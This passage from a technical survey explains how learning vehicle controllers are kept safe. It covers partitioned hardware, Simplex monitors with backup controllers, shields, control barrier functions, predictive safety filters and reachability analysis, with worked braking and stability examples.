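Programs on one chip also share its power supply and cooling. On the Jetson, a batch of 64 images took 102 ms at full power (39.5 W) and 1,026 ms in a low-power mode that drew 14 W. If a training job heats the chip enough to slow it down, the perception software slows down too, even if it never waits for a processor. A car could avoid all of this by training only while parked, but then it would learn about conditions such as ice only after the drive.

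### Priorities, partitions and separate chips

Priority scheduling is the simplest way to protect the control task. A real-time version of Linux lets an urgent task interrupt almost any other, so the control task runs as soon as it is ready. But scheduling only controls access to the processor. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the programs still compete for cache, memory bandwidth and cooling. They also share an operating system, so a kernel crash stops all of them.

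A hypervisor is a layer of software that runs beneath operating systems. The kind that suits vehicles splits one chip into fixed partitions, each with its own cores, memory, devices and operating system. Yen and colleagues measured the effect on a robot arm whose controller runs a thousand times a second. They recorded ten minutes of commands under a mixed workload, then replayed the same workload with the controller in its own partition. The largest deviation from the normal cycle length fell from 321.5 to 32.8 microseconds, and the number of deviations over 50 microseconds fell from 24,442 to zero.

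However, the arm did not miss a cycle in either recording, so the experiment shows that the partition made timing steadier, but not that it was needed to meet a deadline. The hypervisor can also fail. Yen and colleagues used Jailhouse, which malfunctioned under some of the faults deliberately injected in tests reported in *Certify the Uncertified* (2022). Dividing only cores and cache space would not have stopped the attack on the cache bank either, because the system must also limit the requests to each bank.

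Running learning and control on separate chips stops them from competing for caches, memory and processor time, but requires more hardware and wiring. The link between the chips may also be slow or fail.

### The Sant'Anna study

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the partitioned version for two machines at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. On both, a hypervisor called CLARE ran the neural network under Linux in one partition and the safety functions in another.

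The first test machine was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely from the arm's end. The controller has to keep the pole upright. The safety partition had one core and a small real-time operating system. It read the sensors, drove the motor and ran a simple backup controller. The Linux partition had three cores and a neural network with 769 parameters, and had no direct access to the sensors or the motor.

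Every 4 ms, the safety partition measured the angles and put them in a single-message mailbox. Linux collected them, ran the network, and put a motor command in another mailbox. A monitor checked every 2 ms whether the command was fresh and whether the pole was still in a state from which the backup controller could recover it. If either check failed, the backup controller took over. When the experimenters pushed the pole hard, the network began to lose control of it, the backup controller stabilized it, and the network then resumed control.

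Over 10,000 samples, the round trip to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, so the slowest finished about 24 microseconds before the end of the 4 ms period. These measurements do not establish a worst-case execution time, and with so little margin, a longer run could well produce a late command. The design tolerates late commands because the backup controller does not need Linux. Each step timed in the safety partition, such as reading a mailbox or checking the pole's state, took less than 4 microseconds.

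One bad command can move the pole from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one within a single period, so the stability guarantee requires the monitor to check the predicted next state. Nesti and colleagues' monitor checked only the present state. They left out the prediction because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious, and they report that the problem never occurred in their experiments.

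The second machine was a small rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor course with two turns. Both partitions ran Linux this time, but the safety partition used a stripped-down version without internet access. This partition controlled the motors and the lidar, which swept ten times a second and so set the 100 ms period. As the rover approached an obstacle, the partition limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. Messages between the partitions added almost no delay, since over 99% of round trips took 10 microseconds or less.

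Someone then threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the safety partition triggered a stop within one 100 ms period, during which the rover travels 10 cm at the network's top speed of 1 m/s. In a simulated attack, an outside user doubled the network's output, raising its top speed command to 2 m/s. The rover weaved more, but the speed limits slowed it near the walls, and it finished the course without a collision or an emergency stop. This tested the speed limits more than the isolation, because the attacker changed a number that the researchers had provided for the purpose and never tried to break out of the Linux partition or slow down the safety partition.

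The study shows that the arrangement can work on real machines, but it tested only small networks in a few scenarios. Both networks could run on ordinary processor cores, which avoided the GPU contention seen on the Jetson. Both were trained in simulation and did not learn during the experiments. Nesti and colleagues list fine-tuning on the machine as a benefit of their design, but they did not run a training job beside the control task. They also found the design work harder on the rover, because they had to assign every sensor and port to one of the two partitions.

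### Old decisions in new messages

*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) describes a model car that costs about $235 and uses separate chips for communication and control. One chip streams camera images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, which runs the neural network, and another controls the motors and steering. The network outputs a driving decision 10 times a second, the desktop republishes the latest decision 50 times a second, and the motor chip updates the motors and steering 100 times a second. Each stage keeps using the last value it received, so a late image cannot delay motor control. The motor control loop uses only 1% of its chip's processor time.

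The car drove for about 12 minutes over twelve sessions without a collision or a manual intervention. Half of the measured images took longer than 59.5 ms to affect the motors, and the slowest took 308.1 ms. The network accounted for about 2.5 ms, and most of the rest came from the wireless link and waiting. Images sometimes stopped arriving for as long as 1.04 seconds. The motor chip's watchdog sets the speed to zero after 500 ms without a fresh command, as it did during the longest gap.

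These delays did no harm because the car was driving at 0.15 m/s and moved less than 5 cm in the slowest case. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car travels 2 m while a decision is held for 100 ms. The image behind the decision is about 60 ms old when the motors first respond, which adds 1.2 m. The car would travel 10 m before a 500 ms watchdog reacted.

Republishing can hide stale decisions. The motor chip receives a message every 20 ms, and a watchdog that only counted messages would raise no alarm if each one repeated a decision from a second ago, so the system also needs to check each decision's age. The sender stamps each decision with the time the sensor captured its data, and every repeat keeps the original stamp. The receiver compares the stamp with its own clock and rejects anything too old. The car then slows down or the backup controller takes over. If the designers accept 4 m of travel on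 old data, the age limit is 200 ms at 20 m/s and 800 ms at 5 m/s.

The chips' clocks must be synchronized for this to work, since a 10 ms clock error amounts to 20 cm of travel at 20 m/s. Couto and colleagues aligned their clocks to within about 2 ms to measure the delays. They also advise designers to use time stamps rather than assume a fixed time step, because their own system recorded fewer than eight images a second instead of the configured ten.

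### Swapping a model while driving

Online learning produces new weights, and the control loop may have to start using them while the vehicle is moving. Overwriting the old weights in place would be dangerous because, during the copy, the vehicle would be driving on a mixture of old and new layers that nobody had trained or tested. A network with 50 million four-byte weights takes up 200 megabytes, which takes 20 ms to copy at 10 gigabytes a second, or two cycles of a 100 Hz control loop.

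Yen and colleagues describe a safer procedure for settings such as force limits. A change travels between partitions with a checksum, a sequence number and a time stamp. The control partition validates it and applies it completely or not at all, and keeps the last good values if something is wrong. An engineer could extend the same idea to a whole network:

1. The training job writes the new model to a second buffer while the control loop keeps using the first. The job can write only to the spare buffer, and it loses that access when it finishes, so it cannot alter the model after the check.
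2. The fixed part of the system checks the new model. It verifies the checksum, version and layer sizes, and rejects weights that are outside set limits or are not numbers at all. It then runs the model on stored inputs and checks the answers and the running time. These quick tests cannot settle whether the model deserves release.
3. Between two control cycles, the system changes a single value that records which buffer is in use. Every cycle then uses one model from start to finish.
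4. The old model stays untouched in its buffer for a trial period. If the new one runs late or the monitor has to intervene too often, the system changes the value back before the next cycle.

Replacing a recurrent network takes an extra step because the new model can't use the old model's internal state. The two have to run side by side until the new one has built up its own state, and the schedule must already include the computing time for this. Components that depend on each other may also have to switch together. For example, if the new model outputs 40% in situations where the old one output 50%, a planner that brakes at 50% needs a lower threshold as soon as the new model takes over.

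Rolling back restores the old model but not the car's position. If the new model let the car drift towards the kerb for a second, the old model has to take over from there.

### Punctual and wrong

Isolation can ensure that a message arrives on time and intact, but not that its contents are correct. Suppose a learned model estimates that a cyclist ahead is riding away at 6 m/s, when the real speed is 3 m/s. The message arrives on schedule, the checksum matches, and the data is only 40 ms old. A range check would also accept the message, because 6 m/s is a normal speed for a cyclist. Two seconds later, the cyclist is 6 m closer to the car than the planner predicted.

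A better partition would still deliver the same wrong number on time. To catch the error, the safety partition has to compare that number with evidence that does not come from the learned model. The Sant'Anna rover did this by calculating its speed limits directly from lidar distances.

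## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

Both machines in the Sant'Anna study used a design called Simplex, in which a learned controller proposes commands, a backup controller can bring the vehicle to a safe state, and a decision module chooses which of the two drives. A runtime monitor checks the running system against a safety condition, and the decision module hands control to the backup when the condition fails. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

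The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex in the 1990s. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 1998 paper titled "The simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades". The title describes a problem close to online learning, in which new control software may contain faults and the machine has to stay safe while engineers try it out.

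Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the main controller, because the safety argument does not depend on how that controller works. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor.

### Recoverable states

A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but it will. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that can stay acceptable. A recoverable state is one from which the backup controller can still keep the vehicle safe. The set of recoverable states therefore depends on the backup, and it is larger for a car with stronger brakes.

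In each cycle, the decision module predicts the vehicle's next state under the command that the learned controller proposes. If that state is recoverable, the module sends the command to the actuators. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command. A vehicle that starts in a recoverable state therefore always remains in one, because the module accepts only commands that lead to recoverable states and the backup never takes the vehicle out of the recoverable set. A monitor that checks only the present state, as the one at Sant'Anna did, lacks this guarantee.

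Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped lorry, and its backup controller brakes at 6 m/s², starting 0.3 s after the decision to switch. Braking from 20 m/s takes 20²/(2 × 6), or 33.3 m. But the learned controller could accelerate the car at 2 m/s² during the delay. The car would then travel 6.1 m before braking and reach 20.6 m/s, from which it needs 35.4 m to stop. The decision module therefore has to switch at least 41.5 m from the lorry. If it waited until 33.3 m, the car would hit the lorry at almost 10 m/s.

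As with the tyre-grip estimate on snow, the 41.5 m is only as accurate as the assumed braking. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it would need 59.1 m. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) addresses this by letting the verified side update its model of the vehicle from a short stretch of recent sensor data. Its experiments on the AutoRally test platform covered only speed control, and the paper leaves steering and full-size cars to later work. The method also moves learning into the part of the system that was supposed to stay fixed, so the updates need limits.

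Stopping in a straight line has a simple formula, but steering usually does not. Engineers often look for an energy function instead, much like the one in the adaptive control proof. Let *x₁* be the car's sideways distance from the lane centre and *x₂* its sideways speed, scaled so that the limit for each is 1. Collect them in a list *x*, and choose a matrix *P* of weights, so that *xᵀPx* comes out as a single number. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues this number is

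*V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²*,

and the backup applies a sideways acceleration of *−x₁ − x₂*. Working out how *V* then changes over time gives *−0.2x₁² − 2x₂²*, which is negative unless both errors are zero. So if *V* is below 1 when the backup takes over, it stays below 1. The states with *V* below 1 form an ellipse that lies entirely within the limits, and the check takes only a few multiplications.

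The ellipse leaves out some states from which the backup could recover. A car at an offset of 0.9 and drifting outwards at 0.3 has a *V* of 1.125, so the decision module would switch to the backup before the car reached that state. The backup could have recovered from there, with the offset peaking at 0.94. This caution reduces performance, because the decision module overrides the learned controller more often than it needs to.

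### Handing control back

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the learned controller in the original Simplex stays off until a person re-enables it. A driverless car needs an automatic rule, and the obvious one is to return control to the learned controller as soon as the condition that triggered the switch no longer holds.

That rule works badly because it can make the car brake and accelerate repeatedly as it approaches the lorry, which wears out the brakes and alarms the passengers. Suppose the learned controller was holding 20 m/s when the backup took over at 41.5 m, although the decision module had to assume it was accelerating. The backup would then stop the car with 2.1 m to spare. Once the car has slowed to 5 m/s, 4.2 m from the lorry, that spare distance covers the worst case at the lower speed, so the decision module returns control. The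 learned controller speeds up, and the next check triggers the brakes again.

The threshold for returning control to the learned controller therefore has to be stricter than the threshold for taking it away. In the lane example, the backup could take over at *V* = 1 and give control back only when *V* has fallen to 0.5. Phan and colleagues also used two thresholds for a simulated rover. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, a clearance below 0.41 m counted as unrecoverable, but the learned controller could resume only with at least 0.81 m.

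Other designs use time to decide when to return control. A robot in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) had to stay in backup mode for 12.45 seconds after a switch. It stayed within 0.9 m of its path, as planned, but its average speed was lower. Phan and colleagues stress that the choice of return rule does not affect safety, provided that the rule never returns control in a state where the switching condition already holds. The one-step check still covers every command after control returns.

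### What the developer has to verify

In classic Simplex, the developer has to prove that the backup works, that the states classed as recoverable actually are, and that the decision module is correct. Proving that the backup works is often hardest. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that no direct method exists for constructing a trusted backup when the vehicle's motion is nonlinear.

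Their Black-Box Simplex does not require a verified backup. Each time the learned controller proposes a command, an unverified planner adds an escape manoeuvre to it. For the car approaching the lorry, the plan might be to accelerate for one cycle, then brake to a standstill and stay there. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the car stays safe throughout and could remain in the final state forever, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module drops it and continues with the plan stored in the previous cycle, whose next command is to brake. The car therefore always has a plan that has passed the check, even if the planner is a neural network that often makes mistakes. In simulations, two F-16s collided when neural networks flew them directly. With the checks in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle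 and kept 1,500 feet (about 460 m) apart.

Black-Box Simplex moves the difficulty into the run-time check, which has to be fast and needs an accurate model. A plan that was safe when the module stored it may also become unsafe if a pedestrian does something the threat model ruled out.

Phan and colleagues keep the verified backup but retrain the learned controller after a takeover. While the backup drives, the learned controller keeps proposing commands, which the vehicle does not carry out. A simulator computes where each proposal would have led, and a training program updates the network, with a large penalty for proposals that lead to unrecoverable states. The weights change only while the backup is driving, so the learning is online but the model being trained has no control over the vehicle at the time.

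The simulated rover ran 10,000 times through a field of 12 obstacles. The backup took over in 456 runs, which produced about 71,000 updates. In a later test without the backup, the original and retrained networks started from the same 1,000 positions. The original network proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. The retrained network proposed one in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. The 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training.

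A road car would collect such experience slowly. The rover made one update per time step and spent about 156 steps under backup control per takeover. An emergency stop from 20.6 m/s lasts 3.4 seconds, or 34 steps at the rover's rate, so 71,000 updates would take roughly 2,000 emergency stops. The rover also met the same 12 obstacles in training and testing, whereas a road car would meet new ones.

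In a related experiment, Phan and colleagues compared two ways of handling unsafe proposals when training a network with a backup controller. The task was to keep a pendulum upright. In one method, the backup's command replaced the unsafe one and the network trained on the replacement, so it got no signal that its own proposal was a mistake. In the other, the network trained on its own unsafe proposal, with a penalty. All 1,000 test runs with the first kind of network ended in an unrecoverable command, and none with the second kind did.

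A monitor that uses real-time reachability computes a set containing every position the vehicle could reach within a time horizon, rather than predicting one path. The set accounts for uncertainty in the vehicle's speed, its steering and the model. If it overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set, the backup controller takes over.

| Variant | What the developer verifies in advance | What the decision module checks on the road | The learned controller after a takeover |
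|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Simplex | Backup, recoverable states, decision module | Whether the next state is recoverable | Off until a person re-enables it |
| Black-Box Simplex | Decision module | A complete backup plan in every cycle | Resumes when a new plan passes |
| Neural Simplex | Same as classic Simplex | Whether the next state is recoverable | Retrains, then resumes under a stricter threshold |
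| Real-time reachability | Reachability check, and the backup if there is to be a full guarantee | Every position reachable within the horizon | Resumes after a period of safe proposals |

All four depend on a correct model of the vehicle and of how other road users move, and none can react to an obstacle that the sensors miss.

### Tests on driving

Simplex-Drive, described in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021), applies the classic design to lane changes. Its main controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards and penalties. The backup controller uses velocity obstacles, meaning it works out which velocities would make the car collide with a nearby vehicle and picks one that would not. A verified unit switches between the two controllers. The paper gives a formal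 proof of correctness and reports that the system stayed safe throughout simulations of dense traffic without losing performance. The simulations support the proof but do not test its assumptions about real drivers.

Musau and colleagues tested a reachability-based monitor on one-tenth-scale racing cars, in simulation and on hardware. The monitor predicted one second ahead, assuming that opponents would keep their speed and direction, and had 25 ms to compute in each 50 ms control cycle. The backup controller steered towards the largest gap at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped if an obstacle came within half a metre. The main controller regained control after its proposals had been safe for 1.5 seconds.

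They ran 60 simulated one-minute races with each of three main controllers, at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s. Their results tables give these totals:

| Main controller | Races with a collision, no backup | Races with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Simplex succeeded most clearly with the path follower. The neural network still crashed in a fifth of its races, always with two opponents on the track. Musau and colleagues write that collisions also fell for the gap follower, but their figures show a rise. All ten of its collisions with Simplex happened at the lowest speed with two opponents, where it had never crashed without Simplex. The paper does not explain this. The backup controller may have become a slow obstacle for opponents driving at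 0.5 m/s, but that would not explain why the gap follower had no collisions at higher speeds.

The researchers had not verified their backup controller, so some collisions were to be expected. They later eliminated all of them by looking further ahead, but the backup then drove much more of the time. Uncertainty in the model parameters also reduced the neural network's share of driving, from 80% of the time with exact parameters to 45% with 30% uncertainty.

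The one-second horizon would be too short for a road car. The small car can stop within a second from 1.5 m/s, but the car approaching the lorry at 20 m/s needs more than three. With a one-second horizon, its monitor would raise the alarm at 21 m, about 12 m too late to stop even if the car braked instantly. The horizon would have to be about 3.7 seconds, and the reachable set grows quickly with time.

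### Choosing among several backups

A single backup controller has to handle every situation, so it may be able to recover from only a few states. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) let the decision module choose among several backups. Their delivery robot, which travels at up to 1.5 m/s, has to stay within a metre of its path. Its two backups use the same path-following method with different settings, such as speed.

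Before the drive, a program computes the positions and headings from which each backup controller can recover, and the longest time that recovery takes, separately for each range of path curvature. On the road, the decision module estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the regions for that curvature. This gives the learned controller more freedom than a single region valid for every curvature would. The learned controller keeps control as long as at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. If none could, the robot uses the last backup that qualified, and it may switch to a faster one during the recovery. The learned controller regains control when *xᵀPx* has fallen to a set fraction of its limit, rather than after a fixed period.

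These decisions took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle. The robot kept to its limit when the researchers injected faults and when a network trained to copy demonstrations was driving. The guarantee from a one-step prediction holds only for the idealised equations of motion. A real robot has to predict further ahead, for the same reason that the car in the lorry example needed a 0.3-second allowance, and Jäger and colleagues used a more realistic simulation to find how much further.

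### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best evidence from operational use comes from an aircraft whose main controller is a human pilot. The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to F-16 fighters in 2014. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. It compares that path, plus a safety buffer, with a digital terrain map. If the two meet, the system carries out the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

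In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's automatic recovery system rolled it level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system's main requirements were, in order, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers concluded from the timing of these pull-ups that a takeover would not annoy a pilot if it came within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

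The case shows that a monitor with one well-understood manoeuvre can work in service, but it relies on two conditions that do not hold for cars. The ground does not move, so a map can serve as most of the threat model. There is also a pilot on board, so the system can reasonably do nothing when a subsystem it depends on has failed. In a driverless car, the same rule would leave the learned controller in charge without supervision, so a failed monitor has to trigger a stop or some other safe manoeuvre.

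### A motorway lane

A stationary car is often unsafe in a motorway lane, contrary to the assumption in the lorry example. Suppose a car is driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a truck 30 m behind it at the same speed. The monitor rejects a command, and the backup brakes at 6 m/s². If the truck driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², the truck hits the car 3.8 seconds after the car began braking, at a speed difference of about 11 m/s. This can happen even when the proof that the car will never hit anything ahead of it is correct, because that proof doesn't cover collisions from behind.

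Braking at 2 m/s² would avoid this, because the truck would never come closer than about 26 m. But the car would need 156 m of clear road to stop, which it may not have, and it would still end up stationary in a live lane. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car's backup plan could be to steer to the side of the road and stop. On a motorway, that depends on whether there is a gap in the next lane, how the drivers there behave and whether the hard shoulder is free. All of these can change within seconds, so a state that was recoverable by reaching the shoulder may stop being recoverable while the car is changing lanes.

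Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop either, and Hobbs and colleagues describe backups that fly in a safe circle. The nearest equivalent for a car would be to stay in the slow lane, well behind the vehicle ahead, until it reaches an exit or a lay-by. Such a backup might have to drive for several minutes while recognising lanes and other traffic, which would make it much harder to verify than one that only brakes.

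With several backups, the decision module can choose the shoulder or a gentle stop and brake hard only as a last resort. It also needs a rule for when every option breaks some limit. Hobbs and colleagues describe a research system for aircraft that handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, even if it may cross a less important boundary as a result. For the car, the most urgent danger may be the obstacle 40 m ahead or the truck 30 m behind, so the monitor has to track both.

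False alarms also matter more at speed. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the fighter system, where needless takeovers are a serious problem, with lift doors, which can reopen needlessly without much trouble. A needless stop in a car park is similarly minor, but one on a motorway could kill somebody. Making the monitor very cautious to compensate for a learned controller that keeps changing would therefore add some dangers on the motorway while removing others.

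## Shields and other safety filters

The decision module in a Simplex design sends either the learned controller's command or the backup's. A safety filter can also send a command in between. Suppose the learned controller wants to accelerate at 2 m/s² towards a stopped lorry, and the most the car can safely do is 0.5 m/s². The decision module would switch to a backup that brakes at 6 m/s². A filter would accelerate at 0.5 m/s² and leave the rest of the command, such as the steering, unchanged. Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes*, call these responses "transfer" and "projection". They propose using both, with transfer reserved for cases such as sensor failures or weather absent from the training data. Their paper is a concept paper from a company and reports no experiments.

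To pick the nearest safe command, a filter needs a way to determine which commands are safe, so each mechanism below computes something like the set of recoverable states. The mechanisms differ in the model they need and in when they compute this set.

### Shields computed from a specification

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) automatically generate a shield from a specification and an abstraction. The specification defines what must never happen, in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences that has operators such as "always" and "at the next step". The abstraction is a coarse, finite-state model of how the surroundings can respond to each action.

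Their running example is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off 0 to 1, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The program then does the following:

1. It combines the specification and the abstraction into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. In each turn the environment chooses what happens, within the abstraction, and the system chooses an action.
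2. It marks the states that break the specification, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states are the winning region.
3. In operation, the shield allows an action only if every possible response leads to a state in the winning region.

The tank's shield enforces two limits that are not in the specification. It prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second would add 6 litres. It also prevents the valve from closing when the tank holds less than 4 litres.

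The shield can sit in front of the learner and give it a list of safe actions, or behind it and replace unsafe choices. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification and interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation. In their driving test, a simulated car learned to circle a block. Computing the shield took two seconds, and the shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. However, the test had no other traffic, and the shield only needed information about which walls were near.

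The shield has to stay on after training, because a learner that is rewarded for the shield's replacement action may keep proposing the unsafe one, as in the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues.

### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state, however unlikely. On a road this would block nearly every action, so researchers have built shields that tolerate a set level of risk. The common version, a δ-shield, blocks an action only if its risk exceeds that of the safest action by more than a set amount or factor.

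Small risks add up, however. In a made-up example, the limit is a 1% chance of a crash per trip, and the shield allows any lane change that adds no more than 0.1%. A controller that makes 20 such lane changes passes every check and ends up with a risk of about 2%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that δ-shields therefore guarantee nothing about the total. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.)

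They also prove that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit without interfering with some controllers that already meet it. The proof needs only five states. Suppose a car arrives at junction A or junction B with equal probability, and the limit is a 50% chance of a crash, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. At each junction, a reckless move is certain to cause a crash. A controller that is reckless only at A crashes on half its trips, which is within the limit, and so does one that is reckless only at B. A controller that is reckless at both always crashes. When the car is at A, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done at B. If it allows the reckless move at both junctions, the third controller exceeds the limit, and if it blocks the move at either, it interferes with a controller that was within the limit.

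Heck and colleagues give up some freedom to keep the guarantee. Their shield starts as strict as the classical one and adds permissions one by one, each time checking that even the worst controller it would allow stays under the limit. The version that learns during use adds permissions only between runs, because adding them mid-run can let unsafe controllers through.

### Control barrier functions

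Shields of this kind work with a finite list of states. A control barrier function works directly with continuous quantities such as distance and speed. It is a function *h* of the vehicle's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows a command only if

*ḣ ≥ −α(h)*,

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes under that command, and *α* is a continuous, strictly increasing function with *α(0) = 0*. The simplest choice is a constant times *h*. The margin may therefore shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and at the boundary it may not shrink at all. By the main theorem, which *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) reviews, a vehicle that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition never leaves it.

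For the car approaching the lorry, let *d* be the distance, *v* the speed and *b* the hardest braking, and take

*h = d − v²/(2b)*,

the distance that would be left if the car braked fully now. The distance shrinks at the rate *v*, and the speed changes at the rate *a*, the acceleration, so *ḣ = −v − v·a/b*. Putting this into the condition and solving for *a* gives

*a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)*.

With *d* = 60 m, *v* = 20 m/s and *b* = 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 m to stop, so *h* is 26.7 m. If *α* is 0.5 per second, the acceleration limit is −2 m/s², and the filter forces the car to brake. If *α* is 1 per second, the limit is +2 m/s², and the car may speed up.

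Both settings are safe according to the theorem, because the safe set is the same and both require full braking when *h* reaches zero. If the learned controller holds 20 m/s, the filter starts braking 73 m from the lorry with *α* = 0.5 and 53 m from it with *α* = 1. As *α* grows, this distance approaches 33 m, the latest point at which the filter can safely start braking, and the filter behaves increasingly like a monitor. A small *α* makes braking earlier and gentler but overrides the learned controller more.

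With one obstacle in a straight line, the filter sends the smaller of the proposed acceleration and the limit. With steering and several obstacles, it solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the command that meets every condition and is closest to the proposal. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrates this on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. In *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023), the filter corrects a controller that smooths the flow of traffic but is not necessarily safe by itself. *Information Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applies the method to something other than distance, keeping a vehicle where its sensor data allow only one estimate of its position.

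Finding a suitable *h* is the hard part. For example, *h = d − 5*, meant to keep the car 5 m from the lorry, does not work because *ḣ = −v* does not contain the acceleration, so braking has no immediate effect on *ḣ*. The stopping-distance version works because full braking always meets the condition while *h* is positive. There is no general method for finding such a function for a car among cyclists, parked vans and oncoming traffic.

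### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids the search for a barrier function by planning. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one to sit between a learning algorithm and the machine. In a basic version, the filter looks in each cycle for a series of commands *u₀, u₁, …* that makes *u₀* as close as possible to the proposed command, under these conditions:

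- each state follows from the previous one according to the model, *xᵢ₊₁ = F(xᵢ, uᵢ)*
- every state and command stays within its limits, which include not hitting anything
- the last state belongs to a terminal set, in which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill off the carriageway

The filter sends *u₀* and plans again in the next cycle. If the model is exact, a plan always exists, because the rest of the old plan plus one more step in the terminal set is still valid. This property is called recursive feasibility. Wabersich and Zeilinger use a model learned from data and allow for its uncertainty, which can vary with the state and the command.

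Unlike the decision module in Black-Box Simplex, a predictive filter finds the plan itself, so it can change a command slightly instead of falling back on the old plan.

In its basic form, this filter intervenes later than a barrier with a small *α*. At 60 m from the lorry, it would permit any ordinary acceleration, because the car could still stop in time if it began braking one cycle later. If the car held a steady 20 m/s and the cycle were 0.1 seconds, the filter would first change the command about 35 m away and then brake almost as hard as possible. It must also predict the whole stop, which takes 3.3 seconds from 20 m/s, or 34 steps, unless the terminal set also includes moving states from which the car is known to be able to stop.

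### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability solves the same kind of game as a shield, but with continuous motion. The vehicle chooses its commands *u* to stay as far from danger as it can, while an opponent chooses the disturbances *w*, such as gusts or another driver's steering, to bring it as close as possible. Let *l(x)* be the distance from danger in state *x*, negative in a collision. The value *V(x)* is the smallest distance reached starting from *x* if both sides play optimally. If *V(x)* is negative, the opponent can force a collision.

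A program finds *V* by starting with *V = l* at the end of a time horizon and working backwards through the equation

*∂V/∂t + min{0, max over u of min over w of ∇V·f(x, u, w)} = 0*,

where *f* gives the vehicle's motion and *∇V* shows how *V* changes with each part of the state. The minimum with zero stops the value from recovering after a collision. The filter lets the learned controller drive while *V* is comfortably positive and, close to zero, applies the command that maximises *∇V·f*.

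For the car and the lorry, *V* is *d − v²/(2b)*, the barrier function used above. The method can therefore produce barrier functions that an engineer would struggle to guess. It also handles uncertainty directly. If braking could be anywhere between 4 and 6 m/s², the opponent picks 4, which lowers *V* at 60 m and 20 m/s to 10 m, from 26.7 m with braking at 6 m/s².

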